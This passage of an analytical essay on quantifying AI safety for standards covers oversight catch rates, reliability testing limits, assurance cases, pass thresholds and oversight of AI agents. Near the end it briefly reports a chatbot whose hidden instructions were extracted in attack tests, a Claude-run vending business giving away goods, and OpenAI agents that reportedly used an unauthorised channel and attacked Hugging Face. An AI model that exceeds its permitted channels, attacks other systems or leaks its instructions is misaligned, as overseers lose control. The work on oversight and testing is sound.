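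Even the count of crashes involving driver-assistance systems is incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla receives data mostly from crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. Ford's cars did not report airbag deployment to the company. NTSB concluded that the national database of these crashes probably misses many, and recommended that cars record when the system was available and engaged, which alerts the driver received and which faults occurred.

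Those records would help investigators reconstruct a crash. To calculate how often overseers catch errors, an organisation would need more:

| Record | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Hours or number of outputs under oversight | The total against which to compare errors |
| Each output and warning as the overseer saw it | What the overseer had to go on |
| The overseer's decision and its timing, including interventions that ended well | Candidate catches, and whether they came in time |
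| The correct answer for a random sample of accepted outputs | An estimate of missed errors |
| The correct answer for a random sample of rejected outputs | An estimate of real catches and false overrides |

Logs like those described in the European draft standard could supply much of the first three. For the last two, someone has to check cases afterwards, including those that seemed to go well. In Allegheny County, researchers could recalculate the scores instead, which is unusual. But nobody visited the families in the reports that screeners had rejected, so the study can't show how many at-risk children the screeners missed.

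In an invented example, a company's staff receive 100,000 requests from AI agents, approve 93,000 and refuse 7,000. Auditors check 1,000 approved requests at random and find 10 that staff should have refused, which suggests about 930 missed errors. They also check 1,000 refusals and find 200 were justified, which suggests 1,400 catches. The catch rate, or the share of bad requests that staff refused, is 1,400 out of 2,330, or 60%. The false override rate, or the share of good requests that staff refused, is just under 6%.

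The estimate is rough because it rests on only 10 missed errors. Chance variation in that number alone means the catch rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 76%. The company could narrow the range most cheaply by auditing more of the approved requests, especially those where a mistake would do the most damage. It would then need to correct the estimate for having checked those requests more often than the rest.

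## Why these properties resist quantification, and the replies

A company can estimate what share of bad requests its staff catch by auditing 2,000 requests, because bad requests are fairly common. Dangerous failures of a well-built system are far rarer, and the oldest argument against quantifying software safety is that nobody can run a test long enough to count them.

### Failures too rare to test for

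NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in Britain that year.

Software receives a stream of unpredictable inputs, and a share p of them triggers an error. If the program handles K inputs an hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without an error is (1 − p)^(KT). For small p this is almost exactly e^(−λT), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

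Suppose the requirement is a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the tester wants 95% confidence. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, a failure-free test of that length should then have no more than a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

T = −ln(0.05) / λ = 3.0 / 10⁻⁷ = 3 × 10⁷ hours

One system would have to run for about 3,400 years without failing, by the same calculation that gives the rule of 3. If it fails once during the test, it would have to run for about 5,400 years.

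| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Butler and Finelli also examined ways to shorten the test. One is to fix errors as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program still failed on about 8 inputs in 10,000 after six fixes. If the trend continued, it would reach aviation's level of reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those errors would take another 340,000 years.

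Another way is redundancy, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and the failures are independent, two versions will almost never fail together. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. If joint failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, testers could run the system for 100 years without seeing one. The risk of joint failures is also a reason to be cautious about using one AI model to check another.

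Many AI systems make few decisions, which can make them quicker to test because a computer can run through years of inputs in a short time. A program that reads one scan an hour would need 30 million test scans to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁷, and a data centre could process them quickly. Someone would still have to establish the right answer for each scan, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking an output often takes longer than producing it.

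Their argument is weaker for mass-market products. They assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system. The Tesla recall covered about two million cars, which would accumulate 30 million hours in 15 days if each drove an hour a day. But the public would then be part of the test, the company would have to detect every failure, and each software update would change the product under test.

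The argument also applies only to very low failure rates. Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases, and programmers accepted half of the wrong assertions they saw. Testers can measure error rates like these with a few hundred cases. The difficulty of proving a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ is therefore no reason for a standard to omit a pass mark for missed tumours.

### Grading the process instead

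Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. Regulators could accept a failure rate high enough to measure, or stop requiring experimental proof of the rate.

Aviation took the second route for software. DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for airborne software, sets objectives for the development process, and meeting them does not establish a failure rate for the software. Software is assigned one of five levels, from A to E, according to how serious a failure would be. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, while level D has 26 and level E has none. Developers have to trace every requirement to the code and all the code back to a requirement. At level A, they must also show that their tests exercise each condition in a decision and that each condition can change the decision's result on its own.

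Anyone who rejects AI standards because they contain no failure rate is therefore asking for more than regulators ask of flight software. Ladkin (2005), a specialist in system safety, advised engineers to give up claims of ultra-low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues more optimistically that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case. But it is not practical in all cases, so standards are unlikely to make it an explicit objective. A developer who could measure reliability but only follows the standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce the risk.

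The aviation approach transfers only partly to AI, because it relies on reviewers who can read the code and see why each part is there. The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds, and almost any input exercises all of it. The network's behavior depends on millions of learned numbers, and no reviewer can trace any of them to a requirement. EASA's guidance for machine learning sets requirements for the data and the training instead, but these have no safety record comparable to DO-178C's.

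Good process can't make up for a bad requirement. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because its design allowed it to act on readings from a single sensor, and those readings were false.

### Assurance cases and audits

Without a failure rate, someone has to judge a collection of evidence. Bisconti and Galisai want providers to organise it in an assurance case, which links each claim about safety to the tests that support it and states the remaining risk. The case for a tumour-detection program might claim that the program finds enough tumours on the scanners in use, that radiologists catch enough of its errors, and that monitoring would reveal a decline in its performance. An assessor could then challenge a particular link, for example by pointing out that the tests included no scans of children.

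Under their proposal, the provider updates the case whenever it retrains the model or changes the data, and decides in advance which changes require a new evaluation. They acknowledge that assessors will need a common template and vocabulary, which will take time to develop. They do not report a trial of the method.

An assurance case can make a weak argument easier to find, but only if someone is looking for it, as an example from aviation shows. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the fire, had missed the relevant dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record must be safe.

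Owotogbe and colleagues propose 44 "meta-requirements" that describe what any method of auditing robustness should cover. They derived 43 of them from 74 publications and had 128 practitioners rate each one. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. The 44th, on components from outside suppliers, came from the practitioners' comments, and nobody has rated it.

These ratings show that practitioners find the list sensible, but not that it helps auditors find more faults. Owotogbe and colleagues state that they have not evaluated it in real audits. To test it fairly, researchers could give two groups of auditors the same system with known weaknesses, let only one group use the list, and count the weaknesses each group finds.

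### Conditions and attackers that change

The calculation of failure-free hours assumes a constant failure rate. An AI system's failure rate often changes because its surroundings change, and sometimes because attackers learn. A provider could measure an error rate correctly in March and find it out of date by May.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, describe a company's advisory chatbot that looked up answers in a collection of 84,000 documents. The company rebuilt the collection every week. Over three rebuilds in six weeks, the share of invented answers to a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The model had not changed, and none of the rebuilds led the company to reassess the system.

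The case supports the objection, since the original rate would have misled anyone who relied on it. It also supports the usual reply, which is to restrict the conditions of use, monitor the system and test it again when something changes. Paul and Nandy's software compares the current documents with those from the last assessment and requires a new assessment if they differ. The least serious changes trigger an automatic robustness test within four hours, others also require a person to review the risks within 48 hours, and a newly discovered capability requires a complete reassessment. For the chatbot, the full set of tests before deployment added about 45 minutes.

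Retesting is this easy only when the tester already has the right answers. A hospital that wants to know whether its tumour-detection program has deteriorated may have to wait months for biopsies. When nobody yet knows a suitable threshold for a product, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing it in stages, with limits on use and monitoring for early signs of trouble. This gives the provider evidence from real use while exposing fewer people, but a small release is unlikely to reveal rare failures.

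Tamponi and colleagues would make the robustness standards themselves context-specific. General standards would set the terms and principles, and standards for each field would list the relevant risks at each stage of development. The use, the data and the type of model would determine which perturbations to test. For text, a tester might introduce typing errors, replace words or change the style of whole sentences. Nobody has tried the complete scheme, but the UN's lane-keeping rules, which apply only to motorway-like roads, show that its central idea can work.

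None of this gives a stable failure rate under deliberate attack. Attackers can still devise new methods when the operating domain is restricted, and researchers have repeatedly broken defences that passed their developers' tests. The result of an attack test is better understood as a measurement of the system's resistance on the date of the test. A successful attack can still justify keeping a product off the market, because it proves that a weakness exists.

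### Overseers whose performance varies

The share of errors an overseer catches varies with workload, experience and how often the system is wrong. This makes oversight hard to certify before a product is sold. People who translate the law into checks have mostly avoided measuring oversight.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements to verification methods. It divides these into controls, which cover matters such as procedures, documentation and safeguards, and tests of how a system behaves. Five of the seven methods for robustness are tests. All seven for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over and that the logs are tamper-evident, and three of them concern users' consent and preferences. A provider could satisfy all seven without finding out whether an overseer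 notices errors.

The nuclear industry has long quantified human performance. In human reliability analysis, an analyst estimates the probability that an operator will make a given mistake and adjusts the estimate as conditions vary. SPAR-H, a method developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, starts from a 1% chance of error for a diagnosis and 0.1% for an action. The analyst then multiplies the relevant figure by factors for eight conditions, including time, stress and training. If the operator has barely enough time (a factor of 10) and is under high stress (a factor of 2), the chance of a wrong diagnosis is 1% × 10 × 2 = 20%.

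SPAR-H also accounts for people who repeat each other's mistakes. Suppose two reviewers would each miss 40% of errors if they worked independently. If the second is highly dependent on the first, the second's chance of missing an error that the first missed rises to (1 + 0.4)/2 = 70%. Together they miss 28% of errors and catch 72%, compared with 84% if they were independent.

In 1997, Barry Kirwan tested the accuracy of three older methods for making such estimates, using 30 analysts and 30 tasks whose real error rates were known. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the real rates. Later studies with control-room crews in simulators found that analysts using the same method could reach quite different results.

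An estimate that could be off by a factor of ten may be good enough to decide which of a reactor's risks to address first, but it is of little use for overseers of AI, where an estimated miss rate of 5% could mean anything from 0.5% to 50%. Nuclear analysts have to estimate because serious accidents are too rare to count, whereas overseers of AI miss errors so often that testers can measure their catch rate directly by planting errors. The most useful part of the nuclear methods is the list of conditions. A standard could require the provider to measure the catch rate at two or three workloads and error frequencies, and to tell the buyer which ones it tested.

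### Explanations with different purposes

The same explanation can serve one reader and fail another, whereas a dangerous failure of a saw's door stop is a failure for everyone near the saw. A single score for "explainability" would therefore average results for different readers that should be kept separate.

The reply is to specify the audience and the task before choosing the measure. For overseers, the measures are the catch rate and the false override rate. A measure is harder to find for people affected by a decision, since many who ask for reasons want to be treated fairly, and fair treatment has no error rate. But part of what they need can be tested. Suppose a lender gives 200 volunteers a fictional credit file and a notice refusing credit because of a debt that belongs to someone else. The share of volunteers who spot the mistake measures how well the notice helps people challenge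 a wrong decision.

When each test fixes the audience and task, the results of different tests cannot be added up, so a buyer could not compare two products by a single grade. This limits labelling more than safety, because a hospital only needs to know how the explanation performs for its own staff.

### Who should choose the pass mark

Even a perfect measurement doesn't determine what is good enough. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue that developers make value judgements when they choose a metric, balance it against others, select the test data and set the threshold. Their example is an app claimed to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program could come close to that figure by never reporting a case.

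In an invented example, 20 of 10,000 people have a melanoma:

| Program | Melanomas missed | Healthy people referred | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no melanoma" | 20 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Cautious about referring | 4 | 200 | 98.0% |
| Quick to refer | 1 | 1,000 | 90.0% |

The useless program is the most accurate. Choosing between the other two means deciding whether finding three more melanomas is worth 800 more unnecessary referrals, about 267 per melanoma. A dermatologist can describe the harm done by a missed melanoma and by an unnecessary referral, but no experiment can determine how many unnecessary referrals are worth accepting to find one more melanoma.

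How well a program must perform also depends on what it is for. If it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would require it to outperform dermatologists. A program that only supports family doctors might be acceptable with lower performance. The standard "as good as a human" is also ambiguous, because the human could be an average doctor or the best one.

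Standard-setters must also decide how to treat statistical uncertainty. If a program finds 184 of 200 tumours, its measured rate is 92%, with a 95% interval of about 87% to 95%. It passes a 90% threshold if only the measured rate has to pass, which favours providers, but fails if the lower end of the interval has to pass, which favours patients.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standards to leave these choices to providers, because standards committees typically avoid hard questions of value and scientists disagree about acceptable error rates. They doubt that even task-specific standards will address these issues. The drafts published so far mostly support their view.

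Machine safety suggests that this avoidance is a habit rather than a necessity. The matrix in IEC 62061 sets how reliable a protective function must be when a blade could sever an arm. A technical committee made that value judgement, and public authorities make similar ones. For decades, the British regulator HSE has treated a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death as roughly the most that workers should face, and 1 in 10,000 as the limit for the public. Below these limits, employers must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

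So the objection is more about who has the standing to choose a number than about whether one is possible. Bisconti and Galisai would leave the choice to sector profiles. A profile for clinical software would specify, for example, the minimum share of sick patients the program must detect, the minimum share of healthy patients it must clear, and how common the disease is among the people tested. Specialists would choose numbers within their own field, where they know the consequences. But a committee of manufacturers and doctors has no obvious mandate to decide how many missed cancers the public should accept.

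Public authorities have that mandate, and they set most of the thresholds already in use for AI, including those for lane keeping and distracted drivers. But they also compromise, as the EU seems to have done with its 3.5-second limit on looking away from the road. They can at least be challenged in public, and they can tighten a threshold later.

### Thresholds declared in code

Providers who can't wait for a committee or an authority could set the threshold themselves and publish their reasons. Paul and Nandy turned this idea into software that checks a system against 43 criteria before and after release. For robustness, the required pass rate is

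required rate = max(floor, claimed rate − tolerated decline)

The claimed rate comes from the provider's technical documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. If a provider claims that its chatbot resists 92% of attacks, the tolerated decline is 3 points and the floor is 85%, the chatbot must resist at least 89%. The software stores all three numbers with their sources, so an assessor can dispute them.

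The formula favours providers that make modest claims. A provider that claims only 80% has to reach just 85%, because that is the floor. The required score then depends entirely on the floor, and many uses have no benchmark from which to set one. Declaring a threshold makes the value judgement visible, which is better than hiding it, but the provider still makes that judgement.

Unlike most proposals in this field, this one has been tested on working systems. Paul and Nandy ran it on the advisory chatbot and on a program that writes marketing texts, and compared the results with an audit by lawyers and engineers. The software reproduced all eight of the auditors' findings for the chatbot and all four for the marketing program. For the chatbot it took 18 hours of work, compared with 72 for the manual audit, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the problems the software had flagged.

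No human reviewed any of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers before delivery. In an attack test with 200 prompts, 23% extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8% got it to give prohibited advice. Paul and Nandy report that both results breached the required level, but they don't state that level in their account of the findings.

The trial offers encouraging evidence about cost but much less evidence about safety. It covered two systems, the tool's developers ran it, and success meant agreeing with an audit. If the auditors missed a danger, the tool could miss it too and still get a perfect score. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their "failures" depend on their own reading of the law, and warn that a passing result covers only the criteria in the code.

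One of the findings also shows that a threshold in code is precise only if the test behind it is precise. The company reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, and the software reported that this was far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. If "detect" means seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 59 answers are enough, so 50 is only slightly short. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within 5 percentage points, the company needs about 370.

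### Agents that act before anyone can intervene

Article 14 of the AI Act assumes that a person can interpret an output and then disregard or reverse it, but an AI agent may take dozens of actions before anyone has read the first. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act was designed for systems with clear boundaries and stable risks, and that its rules on oversight fit agents poorly.

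They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. The model sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did better at Anthropic but lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it also gave away a games console. A person who approved each sale separately might have found many of the discounts reasonable and missed the pattern.

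*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving much of the overseer's work to before and after the agent acts. Its example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. If she approved every message, she would gain nothing from having the agent, and if she looked only at monthly patterns, she would notice a breach of confidence too late. Instead, she writes down the rules and values the agent must follow and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the rules.

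This account is philosophical and not based on a trial, but it suggests what to measure. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures in specifying the rules, translating them for the system, complying with them and inspecting the results. To measure compliance, a tester could plant 50 messages that the rules require the agent to refer to its owner. If it refers 45, its compliance rate is 90%. Messages about problems the rules don't cover would test the specification, and planted violations in the logs would test the inspection.

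The approach depends on the agent's compliance, which failed when OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised channel and attacked Hugging Face. Rules set in advance therefore need technical limits that hold even if the agent ignores the rules. Paul and Nandy's software adds one kind of limit by sorting actions by consequence. The agent must wait for approval before an irreversible action. It may carry out a reversible action of moderate risk, which a person then reviews within a set time. People check a sample of the rest. This keeps the overseer's attention for actions where a veto still matters, provided someone has classified the actions correctly.

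Later inspection also requires suitable records. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that an ordinary log can't show whether a person was able to intervene, because it lists only each action, its time and whether the system permitted it. The record also has to show who had the authority to stop the action and how much time they had.

Another of his examples involves two agents at one company. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a takeover, and the other is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. Because both actions are permitted, the log would show no violation even if information from the documents reached the traders. Only a record of where each message's content came from could establish whether this happened, and even that record would miss information that a person copied from one screen to another.

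Janssen presents these additions as necessary but not sufficient, since a company can falsify even a detailed record. He has planned an experiment in which three panels of experts judge the same cases. One panel will get a plain log, the second will also see where the information came from, and the third will see both this and labels that sort events by legal category. He has not yet reported results. If the experts with the plain log do as well as those with the fullest record, his criterion is wrong or trivial, and companies don't need to collect the additional information.
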